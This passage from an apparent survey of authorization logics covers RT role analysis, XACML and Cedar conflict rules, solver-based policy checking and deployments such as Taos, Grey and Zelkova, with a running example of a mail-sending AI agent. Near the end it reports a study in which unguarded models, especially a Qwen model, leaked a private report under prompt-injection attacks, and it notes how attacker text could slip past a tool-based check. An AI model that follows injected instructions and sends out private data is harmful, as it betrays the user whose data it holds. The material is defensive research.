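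RT can't express rules such as "nobody may be both the writer and the approver of a summary", because its statements can only add members to roles. An organization can still enforce such a rule if whoever controls the restricted roles reruns the analysis before each change and abandons any change that would make an overlap possible.

This problem is decidable, unlike the 1976 one, for two reasons. Li and colleagues point out that RT statements follow a few fixed patterns, whereas commands in the older model can be arbitrary small programs. RT's two lists also fix the permitted changes from the start, regardless of the current state. In the access matrix, one change can make another possible, and the Turing machine depends on this. Because RT's lists are fixed, they can't express a condition such as "an agent may name helpers only while IT still lists it as vetted". Li and colleagues left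 such conditions for later work, although they would be natural for agents.

Their analysis of RT also keeps a trusted person's statements in the policy and assumes only that the person won't change them carelessly. Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting a trusted subject from the matrix, which also removes its row and column. The analysis would then miss a command that tests a right in that row, even if an untrusted agent could have used it.

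Most large organizations give people permissions through roles such as "manager". Li and Tripunitara (2004), in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, mention a system at Dresdner Bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, far too many for one administrator. They translate two schemes for dividing up the administration into RT. A computer can then decide in polynomial time whether a particular user could ever get a role. Comparing two changing roles is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, the class of problems where a wrong "yes" has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. An organization that lets an agent assign roles can leave the agent off the list of trusted users to find the worst possible outcome.

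### Why containment is harder

Checking a single extreme case cannot settle whether one role always contains another, because adding a statement to the policy may enlarge either role. The difficulty of the question depends on which kinds of statement the policy uses.

If a policy uses only direct membership and inclusion of one role in another, a computer can decide containment in polynomial time. Allowing intersections such as "Store.delegate ∩ IT.vetted" makes the problem coNP-complete. An intersection acts like "and", and several statements defining the same role act like "or", so a policy can encode any problem in propositional logic.

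Linked roles such as "Store.owner.helper" have a different effect, because they behave like strings. In the example, the policy rewrites the name of the delegate role step by step:

Store.delegate → Store.owner.helper → Dana.helper → Assistant.helper → Agent2

Each step changes only the beginning of the name. Li and colleagues use this to show that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can recognize all the names a role could turn into. Checking containment then means comparing two automata, a problem that is decidable and PSPACE-complete.

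With both intersections and linked roles, the problem is at least that hard. Li and colleagues show that it is still decidable, because if any future policy violates the containment, one of at most exponential size does. This puts the problem in the complexity class coNEXP, but its exact difficulty remains unknown. Combining "and" with chains of names also made access decisions exponential in the 1993 calculus. Li and colleagues suggest using two fast methods, one whose only errors are missing true containments and one whose only errors are accepting false ones, so that any answer they agree on is certain.

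General Datalog has no such protection, and containment between recursive programs is undecidable. A recursive rule is one that refers back to itself, directly or through other rules. Suppose a and b are two kinds of link between principals, and consider:

```
accepted(x, z) :- a(x, y), b(y, z)
accepted(x, z) :- a(x, y), accepted(y, w), b(w, z)
```

This program accepts any chain of a-links followed by the same number of b-links. A finite automaton can't recognize that pattern, because it would have to count without limit. The rules work like a context-free grammar, the kind that defines the syntax of programming languages. Every context-free grammar has a matching Datalog program.

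Given two of these programs, the second accepts everything the first does, whatever facts it receives, exactly when the second grammar generates every string the first does. If the first grammar generates a string that the second doesn't, a chain of facts spelling out that string is a counterexample. So an algorithm for deciding containment between programs would also decide whether one context-free grammar generates every string another does, and no algorithm can do that.

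Evaluation ends because it works on one finite set of facts, but containment has to consider infinitely many possible sets. A policy without recursion avoids this difficulty, but it must fix the maximum length of a delegation chain in advance. That limit seems acceptable for a team of agents that may only need two or three steps.

In the table, "now" refers to deciding one request against the present policy, and "ever" refers to what later changes could bring about.

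| Language or model | Question | Complexity | For an agent that creates resources or delegates rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 calculus, all formulas | Does this formula hold? | Undecidable, but recursively enumerable | Some delegation structures could keep a monitor searching forever |
| 1993 calculus, general access problem | Now | Exponential time | Mixing joint signatures with long quotation chains can overwhelm the monitor |
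| 1993 calculus, restricted form | Now | Practical algorithm, sound and complete | Chains of "for" work if the access list allows for their length |
| ICL and its two extensions | Now | PSPACE | Delegation is decidable but may be slow, and new principals need their own rules |
| PolicyMaker, arbitrary programs | Now | Undecidable | An agent could submit a credential that never finishes running |
| PolicyMaker, time or output limits or monotonicity alone | Now | NP-hard | The agent's credentials may be too costly to combine |
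| PolicyMaker, bounded, monotonic and authentic | Now | Polynomial | Delegation is manageable if the agent's credentials obey the conditions |
| Datalog, limited variables per rule | Now | Polynomial in the number of facts | New files and delegations slow the check but can't prevent an answer |
| Access matrix, general | Ever | Undecidable | No general method can certify that a right won't spread |
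| Access matrix, no creation | Ever | PSPACE-complete | The agent can pass on rights but create nothing, and analysis may still take too long |
| Access matrix, one step per command | Ever | NP-complete to find a leak; polynomial for fixed commands | The agent can't create a file and become its owner in one command |
| Take-grant | Ever | Linear time | The agent may create and delegate freely, but only by the fixed rules |
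| RT, who could gain or lose a role | Ever | Polynomial | The organization can bound the effect of anything the agent signs |
| RT containment, basic statements | Ever | Polynomial | Simple delegations are easy to check against a general rule |
| RT containment, with intersections | Ever | coNP-complete | Requiring two conditions for access can make the check slow |
| RT containment, with linked roles | Ever | PSPACE-complete | Letting agents name further agents can make the check slower still |
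| RT containment, with both | Ever | PSPACE-hard, within coNEXP | An answer always exists, but large policies may need approximate methods |
| Recursive Datalog containment | Does one policy always cover another? | Undecidable | No general method can compare two policies that allow delegation chains of any length |

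## What happens when rules conflict or are revised?

Dana has authorized the assistant to mail Lee, who works at another organization. Suppose the IT department then adds a rule that no agent may mail an outside address. The two rules conflict because Dana's permits a message to Lee and IT's forbids it.

A conflict, in which rules both permit and deny the same request, is easy to confuse with other faults. If no rule applies to a request, the policy has a gap. If deleting a rule would never change a decision, the rule is redundant. A set of logical statements is inconsistent if it implies "false", because permission for every request then follows. A conflict would be an inconsistency if "deny" meant "not permit". Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, keep "deny" separate from "not permit", so that a policy can leave some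 requests undecided. Under their definition, a conflict is not a contradiction, but the monitor must still either allow or refuse the request.

### Policies that only permit

A language without prohibitions, such as RT, can't produce conflicts. At most, two overlapping statements grant the same access twice. Missing credentials do little harm because they can only cause a wrongful refusal.

But such a language can't express exceptions ("anyone on the team except Bob") or guarantee that nobody holds two roles at once. Etalle and Winsborough, in *Integrity Constraints in Trust Management*, keep RT's permissive statements and add constraints, which require every member of one group to belong to another. In their example, an emergency centre wants all its hazardous-materials staff to have access to a federal database, whose owner authorizes each user individually. The owner has so far authorized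 only Rollins, so the constraint still holds if the police add Rollins to their response staff. If they add Burke, who has the right training but no database access, the constraint fails and the centre receives a notice.

A notice may come too late, and some principals won't cooperate with the monitoring. As a fallback, those who do cooperate can rerun Li and colleagues' safety analysis before each change they make.

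### Prohibitions and withheld information

Prohibitions can express exceptions directly, but they are risky if the requester supplies the information that triggers them. In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) imagine an organization whose members are Austrian, French, or both, and a document that no Austrian may review. One policy denies Austrians and allows everyone else. It should refuse a reviewer with both nationalities, but it allows the review if they disclose only the French one.

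They call a policy resistant if hiding information never helps. Writing a request as a set of facts about the requester, this means that for all requests q′ and q,

if q′ ⊆ q and the policy allows q′, then it allows q.

A policy that allows French reviewers and denies everyone else is resistant, but it also admits the reviewer with both nationalities, so a resistant policy can still be wrong. Griesmayer and Morisset's tool looks for a counterexample and then for a proof of resistance. Whatever it finds is correct, but it sometimes finds neither. Resistance can also follow from how a policy is built. *PTaCL* (2011) proves it for policies that use only "and" and "deny by default", as long as withholding information never helps satisfy their conditions and the monitor grants access only when "permit" is the only possible answer.

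An agent under an attacker's control can withhold information. A rule such as "an agent that has read an untrusted web page may not send mail" therefore works only if the monitor itself records what the agent has read. IT's rule about outside addresses is less vulnerable to this, since the agent must give the recipient's address to send a message.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, lets the policy's author choose how to combine rules that disagree. Consider three rules, in this order:

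1. Permit the assistant to mail Lee.
2. Deny any agent's mail to an outside address.
3. Permit any agent to mail a text that Dana has approved.

The assistant makes two requests. The first is to mail Lee a text that Dana hasn't approved, so rules 1 and 2 apply. The second is to mail an approved text to another outside address, so rules 2 and 3 apply.

| Combining rule | How it decides | Unapproved text to Lee | Approved text to another outsider |
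|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One Deny defeats any number of Permits | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | One Permit defeats any number of Denies | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | The first rule that applies decides | Permit | Deny |
| Only-one-applicable | Two applicable policies count as an error | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

(XACML uses only-one-applicable for whole policies, so the last row treats each rule as a policy of its own.)

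Deny-overrides suits limits that an organization wants to hold no matter what anyone else grants, because adding a Permit can never undo a Deny. Amazon's Cedar language always works this way. But anyone who writes a prohibition gets a veto. Dana's authorization for Lee now has no effect, and the only remedy is to write an exception into rule 2. *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context* (2013) points out that when partners merge their policies, the prohibitions may cover every permission, leaving a policy that authorizes nothing.

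Under permit-overrides, a prohibition is a default that any applicable permission can lift. First-applicable, common in firewalls, makes exceptions easy to write because the author can put them above the general rule. But moving a rule can change its effect, and anyone who can insert a rule at the top can override the rest, so first-applicable seems a poor choice where agents can add rules.

### When a rule can't be evaluated

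Suppose the directory that lists the organization's own addresses is down, so the monitor can't determine whether rule 2 applies to Lee. XACML has error values that record what the rule could have returned if the check had not failed: Indeterminate{D} means Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} means Permit but not Deny, and Indeterminate{DP} means either.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML 3.0, defines the combining rules in pseudocode. Here rule 2 yields Indeterminate{D} and rule 1 yields Permit, so deny-overrides returns Indeterminate{DP}, because rule 2 might have denied the request if it had worked. If the only error is instead Indeterminate{P} and another rule permits the request, the answer is Permit.

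The software that enforces the decision must still handle an error. *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (Ramli, 2015) describes two conventions. A deny-biased enforcer allows a request only if the answer is Permit, while a permit-biased one refuses only if the answer is Deny. An intruder can get past a permit-biased enforcer by finding a request that no rule covers. An attacker who could crash the directory would also get in, because the resulting error is not a Deny.

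A policy can avoid ambiguous answers by using deny-unless-permit, which turns everything except Permit into Deny. Applied directly to the three rules, however, it would stop at the Permit from rule 1 and ignore rule 2, even when rule 2 works. Combining the rules by deny-overrides first, then applying deny-unless-permit to the result, avoids this problem. The assistant's message to Lee then fails while the directory is down, as it should.

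The 2026 draft drops only-one-applicable. It also makes the pseudocode binding and the English descriptions explanatory. XACML 3.0 had described its meaning in ordinary language. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson replaced that description with a formal definition so that tools could analyse policies.

### Negation in layers

Deny-overrides takes one line of Datalog, if the language allows "not":

```
allowed(x, r) :- permit(x, r), not deny(x, r)
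```

Adding "not" makes the order of evaluation matter. If the program checks that nothing denies the request before it has finished deriving denials, it may grant access by mistake. Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the predicates into layers, so that "not" only refers to a lower layer. The program completes each layer before starting the next, so here it derives every permit and deny before it works out what is allowed, and there is exactly one result.

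Some rules can't be put in layers:

```
sender(x)  :- agent(x), not blocked(x)
blocked(x) :- agent(x), not sender(x)
```

Suppose an agent is a sender if it is not blocked, and blocked if it is not a sender. Neither predicate can be evaluated first, and the rules allow two outcomes, called stable models: the assistant is a sender and not blocked, or it is blocked and not a sender. *A Logical Framework for Reasoning about Access Control Models*, by Bertino, Catania and colleagues, allows such rules because they can describe more kinds of access control, and lets an administrator choose among the outcomes. Stratified rules are better for a monitor that must decide every tool call by itself, because they rule out this circularity and always give a single outcome.

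Bertino and colleagues also show that who has access can depend on when a system resolves conflicts. Suppose the second agent may read whatever the assistant may read, and IT then forbids the assistant to read the report. If the system derives all permissions first and removes the forbidden ones afterwards, the assistant loses access but the second agent might keep it. They therefore resolve conflicts first and derive further permissions only from those that remain.

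Layers don't help, however, if the credential that would trigger a denial never arrives.

### Finding conflicts with a solver

An author would rather find conflicts before an agent does. Testing sample requests may miss some, but an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, can cover every request at once. Take one permission and one prohibition:

P: recipient = Lee ∧ pages ≤ 10

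D: outside(recipient) ∧ pages > 8 ∧ ¬reviewed

The rules conflict if some request satisfies P ∧ D. Given that Lee's address is outside, the solver finds such a request, an unreviewed nine-page text addressed to Lee. If the author lowers the limit in P to eight pages, P ∧ D requires a page count of at most eight and also more than eight, which is impossible. The solver then reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, so the author knows that no request can trigger this conflict.

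The same method finds the other faults:

- If ¬P ∧ ¬D is satisfiable, there is a gap.
- If P ∧ ¬D is unsatisfiable, the permission has no effect under deny-overrides.

It can also compare versions of a policy. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) looks for requests that one policy allows and another doesn't, and can count them to measure how much more permissive one policy is than the other. *Say What You Mean* (2025) uses a solver to check policies that a language model has drafted. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) translates whole policies, including their combining rules, into formulas.

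The method works only if the conditions belong to a decidable theory, as *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (2015) notes. Comparing a page count with a limit is decidable, but no algorithm can solve all equations that multiply unknown whole numbers. A solver also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception, which is a conflict that the policy's author wants. The formulas describe a single request at a single moment, so they miss faults that appear only as circumstances change.

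### Policies in a changing environment

Dougherty and colleagues draw on their experience with software that manages papers for academic conferences, where almost all the interesting bugs involved access control. They compare two policies for reviewers. Under the first, reviewers may review any paper assigned to them, and may read a paper's scores once they have submitted a review. The second drops the assignment requirement and adds that reviewers must have no conflict of interest, both to review a paper and to read its scores.

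If a reviewer submits a review and the chair then learns that the reviewer has a conflict of interest, the first policy still lets the reviewer read the scores. Nobody could find this leak from the policy's text alone, because it depends on whether the software lets conflicts of interest change after papers are assigned.

Their method models the surroundings as a state machine. Each state contains the current facts, such as who has reviewed what, and events move the system from one state to another unless the policy denies them. A program can then search the reachable states for a bad one, such as one where an author may read scores. For a fixed question, the search takes time polynomial in the number of states and the number of people and things in the model.

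The model also helps compare policies. Suppose someone replaces "reviewers who have reviewed the paper may read its scores" with "reviewers assigned to the paper may read its scores". Logically, neither condition implies the other. But if the software accepts reviews only from assigned reviewers, the new rule permits everything the old one did, and the search confirms this.

These results require someone to build a finite model of the environment. The analysis can raise false alarms if the model includes too many states, or miss leaks if it leaves out real ones. Working without such a model is unpromising because general reasoning about changing facts quickly becomes undecidable.

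### Why a wider permission can break a workflow

Dougherty and colleagues treat a policy as a filter on events. Permissions that run out are more complicated, because each call can use up something a later call needs. *Agenra*, the 2026 study whose Lean monitor uses up approvals before a tool runs, examines what happens when developers revise such permissions.

Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. The monitor keeps an ordered list of two permissions, the first for one deletion of B and the second for one deletion of A. It counts each call against the first permission that matches and has uses left. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file.

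| Calls | Original list | After widening the first permission |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then B | Both allowed | A uses the first permission, so B is refused |
| A, then A | Second call refused | Both allowed |

The change breaks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one. Ordinary checks would miss the broken workflow because every call the old policy allowed is still allowed on its own, and a test succeeds if it deletes B before A. The revised policy breaks two of the six workflows the researchers wanted to keep.

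No method of choosing permissions as requests arrive can avoid this problem in every case. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. If the agent starts with A, the monitor must use up one of them. Using the first rules out B, while using the second rules out C. The better choice depends on the agent's next request, which the monitor can't predict. Barth and Mitchell proved this limit in 2006 for digital media licences, and it applies directly to agents that choose their calls as they go.

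### Certifying a revision

*Agenra* instead keeps the simple first-match rule and checks each revision in advance. The check uses a simulation, which is a relation between the usage counters of the old policy and those of the new one. It must meet two conditions:

1. The starting counters are related.
2. From any related pair, if the old policy can charge a call, the new one can too, and the resulting counters are again related.

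It follows step by step that the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one did, however long.

No such relation exists for the widened list. After the agent deletes A, the old policy still has its permission for B, while the new policy has only its permission for A, so only the old policy can authorize deleting B.

Raising a limit does work, because each permission always has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old. When a call arrives, the new policy deducts a use from either the same permission as the old policy or an earlier one. If it's the same permission, both policies lose one use and the comparison still holds. If it's an earlier one, that permission had already run out under the old policy, so the new policy still has at least as many uses left after the deduction.

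*Agenra* recognizes several kinds of change as safe from their form alone: raising limits, adding permissions at the end of the list, and swapping permissions that never match the same call. For other changes to permissions with finite limits, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. Because Lean does the checking, the Python program does not need to be trusted, much as in proof-carrying authorization.

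The researchers tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all the old workflows and 30 didn't. The checks certified all 21 (16 by form and five by simulation) and none of the 30. Replaying the calls confirmed every lost workflow.

This clean result comes from a small, handmade collection and doesn't show how often the checks would succeed on revisions that developers actually make. The researchers certified one real change, in which the app builder Dyad doubled its agent's free-message limit from five to ten. But Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the limit after a time, and the model omits both, so the result covers only successful messages within one period. More generally, the proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at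 a time, that outside services return the same results under both policies, and that the Python code connecting the monitor to its tools is correct.

### Why preserving workflows isn't safety

If Adm(policy) is the set of call sequences that a policy admits, the certificate establishes

Adm(old) ⊆ Adm(new)

whereas safety requires

Adm(new) ∩ Forbidden = ∅

The first condition doesn't limit what else the new policy allows, so a policy that allowed everything would satisfy it. In the file example, adding a second permission to delete A at the end of the list preserves every workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice.

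The study's main application is almost the same as Dana's task. An agent must look up Alice's address and send her one message containing the public fields of a private report. Raising the lookup limit from one to two lets the agent check the address again but still send only one message. Raising the message limit as well lets the agent send a second message if a reviewer approves it. Both revisions receive certificates because neither breaks an existing workflow.

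A separate analysis therefore searches for forbidden sequences. It found none in workflows of up to eight events, counting tool calls and approvals, when the limit was one message, but it did find a sequence with a second message when the limit was two. The search took less than a second for six events and more than two and a half minutes for eight, and finding no forbidden sequence doesn't rule one out in longer workflows.

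The researchers also ran language models on an earlier version of the report policy. Under fixed prompt-injection attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 trials, and an unguarded Hermes model sent it in one of 20. With *Agenra* or a simpler handwritten guard, neither model sent it. However, Qwen completed the task in only five of 20 trials and Hermes in 10, with or without a guard. Three configurations of Claude resisted all the scored attacks even when unguarded, so those trials showed no security benefit from the guards.

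That earlier policy required the message to be public but not to come from the report, so an agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. When the researchers replayed calls that the models had proposed, the policy admitted five of this kind. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. The revised policy rejects all five calls and still allows the six legitimate orders of steps. But it checks only the last tool, so an attacker's text still gets through if the agent runs it through that tool first. Closing this gap takes another rule about what the tool received.

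## Where have these systems been used, and with what result?

Researchers have been building authorization logics into working systems since about 1990. Some had everyday users and others ran only in tests, but none became the usual way to control access. Industry later adopted parts of the idea. Amazon in particular uses logic to check its customers' policies on a very large scale, and now also agents' tool calls.

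### Taos and the web prototype

Taos, an operating system from Digital Equipment Corporation's research centre in Palo Alto, put the calculus of "says", "speaks for" and "for" into daily use. Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff relied on it for a year, mostly through a file system called Echo. When a user's machine first contacted a file server, authenticating the user took 143 milliseconds. Delegating authority to someone on another machine took 671 milliseconds, and more than a third of that was spent creating a single digital signature. Taos stored the results for about half an hour, so users didn't have to wait this long every time they opened a file.

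The year of use tested some parts of the calculus more thoroughly than others. Administrators adopted special roles when they needed access to sensitive files, but Echo never used general delegation. Many existing programs could handle only simple names, so Taos had a procedure that reduced "workstation for Bob" to "Bob". In Dana's case, the same procedure would turn "the assistant for Dana" into "Dana", so the mail service could no longer give the assistant less authority than Dana.

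In an early test of proof-carrying authorization (PCA) on the web, Bauer, Schneider and Felten timed their prototype on a page of exam answers that a professor had restricted to students of one course (*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, 2002). Before a student could read the page, their proxy had to combine the server's rule with a signed statement from the university registrar.

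| Situation | Time to fetch the page |
|---|---|
| Nothing stored on either side | 3.2 seconds |
| Student has already visited the site | 1 second |
| Proxy already has all the facts it needs | 0.6 seconds |
| Student has already proved access in this session | 0.175 seconds |
| Page has no protection | 0.05 seconds |

Each additional link in a delegation chain would add about 0.6 seconds, because the proxy would fail to find a proof, fetch another fact and try again. Each search for a proof took at least 0.2 seconds, and longer as the proxy accumulated facts. Bauer and colleagues attributed much of this delay to their general-purpose theorem prover, which they thought was more than ten times slower than it needed to be.

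Proof size was also a problem. "Says" and "speaks for" were definitions in a more basic logic, so proofs depended on several thousand lines of lemmas about them. The proxy sent a web address and a cryptographic fingerprint of the lemmas instead of sending the lemmas each time. The server fetched and checked them once, then reused them for everybody.

In the fastest protected case in the table, the student had already proved access and was returning to the page, so the server accepted a secret session identifier instead of a new proof. Anyone who stole the identifier could also read the page, so the system sent it only over encrypted connections.

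### Opening office doors with Grey

Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, used PCA on smartphones to unlock office doors and log in to computers. In *Smartphone-based Access Control*, Bauer gives the example of Scott, who needs to enter Bauer's office to grade exams. The door requests a proof from Scott's phone that Bauer says to open it. Scott's phone can't complete the proof alone, but it determines that Bauer could supply the missing credential and contacts Bauer's phone. Bauer can approve the one visit, let Scott speak for him in general, or certify that Scott is a student or a faculty member, since existing rules admit both groups. Bauer certifies that Scott is a student, and the phones complete the proof.

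The original plan was to equip more than 65 doors with Grey for about 150 people, but the deployment that Bauer describes had about 35 doors and just over 30 users. In a year-long study of 19 users, active users opened doors with Grey about 12 times a week. Five relied almost exclusively on Grey to get into their own offices, and three gave away their keys.

Several people stopped using Grey actively after one failure at a bad moment. Vega (2009), summarizing the Grey research in *Smart Phones*, mentions a user whose requests fell from 28 to 7 after a lockout. People complained that Grey was slow, although opening a door with a key took about as long. When someone was slow to approve a request, the delay looked like a malfunction. Users also chose options they understood over ones that would have suited them better. Most participants were computer scientists and engineers, but education and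 background seemed to make little difference.

Grey did better at letting people set the rules they wanted. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) asked eight people in charge of offices and other rooms to say who should be able to enter and under what conditions, which produced 244 rules. Some owners wanted a record of each visit, a notification, or the chance to approve it on the spot. A metal key can't do any of this, so an owner has to either hand one over, which is too permissive, or keep it, which is too strict. The researchers found that the owners' Grey policies were more secure than their arrangements with keys and matched their wishes more accurately.

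Doors sometimes stayed locked to people whom the owner would have admitted, because nobody had set up the permission. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, looked for such omissions in the records of 10,911 attempts by 29 users to open 25 doors. If people who used a certain office usually also used the lab, and someone new began using that office, their program suggested that the lab's owner give that person access to the lab too. In simulations it correctly predicted 58% of the permissions that owners intended but hadn't yet created, and it would have prevented 43% of the long delays at doors.

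This method seems less suitable for agents. A person who shares an office with lab users probably needs access to the lab, but an agent's needs change with each task, and an attacker could exploit any permissions it doesn't need.

### PCFS, Nexus and KeyNote

A short proof check hardly matters when opening a door, which takes several seconds, but opening a file takes far less time. The first version of PCFS, Garg and Pfenning's file system for Linux, checked a proof on every access, which caused visible delays. Garg and Pfenning (2009), in *A Proof-Carrying File System*, therefore moved the proof check ahead of file access. The user submits a proof to a trusted verifier and receives a signed capability called a procap. It contains the user, the file, the permission, and any conditions on the time or the file's current state. The file system then checks the procap instead of the proof.

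Garg and Pfenning tested their file system on the rules for US intelligence files, which they wrote as 35 logical formulas. The largest proofs had 1,100 steps, relied on 70 certificates and took nearly 100 milliseconds to verify. Checking such a proof for every operation would limit the system to about ten operations a second. The system instead checks a procap, a capability issued after a proof has been verified. This typically took between 10 and 100 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time or less. Garg and Pfenning also proved that a procap never permits an access that checking the proof directly would have refused.

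Unpacking, compiling and deleting one large program took 126 seconds in PCFS and 114 seconds in a similar file system without the checks. Creating files was about three and a half times slower in PCFS, because it issues six procaps for every new file so that programs can use temporary files without an administrator writing rules for them. This would noticeably slow an agent that creates many small files. These benchmarks show that the design is fast enough, but they don't measure how well people would cope with the certificates.

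Nexus, an operating system from Cornell University, extended the logic to claims about software. A security chip can report a fingerprint of the program a computer is running, but the service receiving the report has to recognize every acceptable version of every program. *Logical Attestation*, by Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, replaces this fingerprint with unforgeable logical statements about the program's properties. A mail service could then accept any agent software that came with credible evidence that its tool calls pass through a monitor. Nexus ran on ordinary PCs with a security chip. Its first public release, in December 2009, could run some existing applications, such as a media player, according to the software directory OSDN (2009).

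KeyNote was used more in ordinary software. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security, built KeyNote into isakmpd, a program that sets up encrypted connections between machines. When another machine proposes a connection, isakmpd uses KeyNote to check whether the local policy and that machine's credentials permit it. Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues also used KeyNote on OpenBSD in *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* (2000), where each machine enforces the organization's network rules itself.

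OpenBSD later gained a simpler configuration file for the same encrypted connections. Administrators who use it start isakmpd with an option that turns off the KeyNote check.

### Why adoption stayed small

Slow proof search explains some of the early difficulty with proof-carrying authorization (PCA), but not why it didn't spread later. Taos, the web prototype and PCFS all did the slow reasoning once and stored the result. Computers have also become much faster since 2002. If speed had been the main obstacle, PCA should have spread as the delays shrank.

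Handling credentials is a more serious problem. Somebody has to issue keys, sign statements, publish them where requesters can find them, and replace them when they expire. Even the student's proof could require an extra fact about the difference between the registrar's clock and the server's. Simpler uses of certificates have caused trouble too. One organization's wireless network required each user to look up their network card's hardware address, request a certificate, install another one, and configure the connection software. A redesigned system made this process about a hundred times faster.

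Bauer recognized in 2003 that security systems often require too much of their users, who then ignore most of the features. The web prototype confined the complexity to the initial setup, after which access was automatic. This helps people reading a web page, but somebody still has to do the setup. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators of buildings and file systems. They found three sets of practical requirements that existing technology ignored or met poorly, and a more expressive logic doesn't necessarily meet any of them.

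Grey's usefulness also depended on how many people had it. The researchers chose participants who worked with other Grey users, but many of the participants' colleagues had no Grey phone and so couldn't receive access through it. PCA between organizations has the same problem on a larger scale. A signed statement from the registrar is useful only if other services accept it, and they have little reason to do so until many organizations issue such statements.

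With OAuth, the service that issues the token already has the user's account and its own rules, so it needs no outside statements or proof. PCA has an advantage when permission depends on statements from several organizations, but most web services rarely faced that situation or could avoid it by giving everyone an account. This is probably the best explanation for why OAuth spread on the web and PCA did not, although the causes are hard to separate, since credentials would have become easier to manage if more services had wanted them.

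### How Amazon checks policies with a solver

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write policies that control access to their stored files, databases and programs. AWS has the policies and can evaluate them quickly, so nobody has to supply a proof. But a customer may not realize what a policy allows, and a mistake can expose private files to the whole internet.

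An AWS policy consists of Allow and Deny statements. Each one specifies which principals, actions and resources it covers, and perhaps further conditions. Zelkova, a tool that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), turns every statement into a logical formula that is true of the requests it covers. If A₁ to Aₘ are the formulas for the Allow statements and D₁ to Dₙ those for the Deny statements, the policy allows exactly the requests that satisfy

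(A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)

The first half expresses default denial, since a request that matches no Allow statement makes it false. The second half is deny-overrides.

Suppose Dana's organization wants outsiders to read only files whose names begin with "reports/public/". Someone saves typing and writes "reports/pub*", where the star stands for any text. Let P be the formula for this policy and Q the formula for what the organization intended. Zelkova asks an SMT solver for a request that satisfies

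P ∧ ¬Q

and the solver can answer with an outsider's request for "reports/pub-draft". After someone corrects the policy, the formula has no solution, which proves that no file name of any length gets past the intended limit.

Text patterns like these make the problem PSPACE-complete, so some queries could in theory take far too long. In practice, Zelkova gives a query to several solvers and uses the first answer. In 2018, Zelkova was running many millions of times a day. Rungta's *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) reports that use grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years.

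Rungta attributes this growth partly to customers not having to write specifications. Few would write a specification as a logical formula, so Amazon built common questions into its products, such as whether a policy makes stored files public or which outside accounts can reach a resource. The number of queries shows that a solver can work reliably at this scale, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the solver prevented, since one policy can generate many queries and most policies may be fine.

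Zelkova's comparison also covers only the current policies. It does not show whether the assistant could later rewrite them, which is the safety question Harrison and colleagues posed in 1976.

### Cedar

AWS's policy language had developed alongside AWS and was not designed for easy analysis. Amazon designed Cedar for developers who want to control access within their own applications, and released it as open-source software in 2023. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues describe its design in *Cedar* (2024).

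A Cedar policy is either a permit or a forbid. These two cover part of Dana's task:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource == Mailbox::"dana"
) when { context.recipient == "lee@example.org" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource
) unless { context.label == "public" };
```

The first policy allows the assistant to send mail from Dana's mailbox to Lee. The second forbids anyone to send mail without a public label. The application supplies details of the request in the "context". Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid applies, so the order of the policies doesn't matter.

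If Cedar can't evaluate a policy, it skips that policy and decides using the others. For example, if the application doesn't supply a label, the forbid above produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the permit lets the message through. Refusing every request whenever a policy produces an error would avoid this, but one faulty policy could then shut down a whole application.

Cedar addresses this with a validator, which checks policies in advance against a schema listing what information each kind of request contains. If the schema marks the label as optional, the validator rejects the forbid policy until its author adds a test for whether a label is present. If the schema marks the label as required, the application has to reject requests without one. A developer who skips these checks gets much weaker protection.

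Cedar has no loops, recursion or user-defined functions, so evaluating a policy always finishes. It can match text against simple wildcard patterns but doesn't support full regular expressions, which can describe more complex patterns. Groups can contain other groups, but the application has to supply the memberships as data.

These limits also make exact analysis possible. Group membership is transitive, so a member of a team within a department is also a member of the department. Stating this rule for every possible user and group would require "for all", which solvers often handle badly. But a Cedar policy has no loops, so it can refer to only a limited number of users and groups in any one request, and the translation only needs to state the rule for those. The translation is sound and complete, so the solver is correct both when it reports that two sets of policies allow the same requests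 and when it reports a difference.

In Cutler and colleagues' tests, Cedar also made decisions about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two open-source alternatives.

### Proving the model and testing the program

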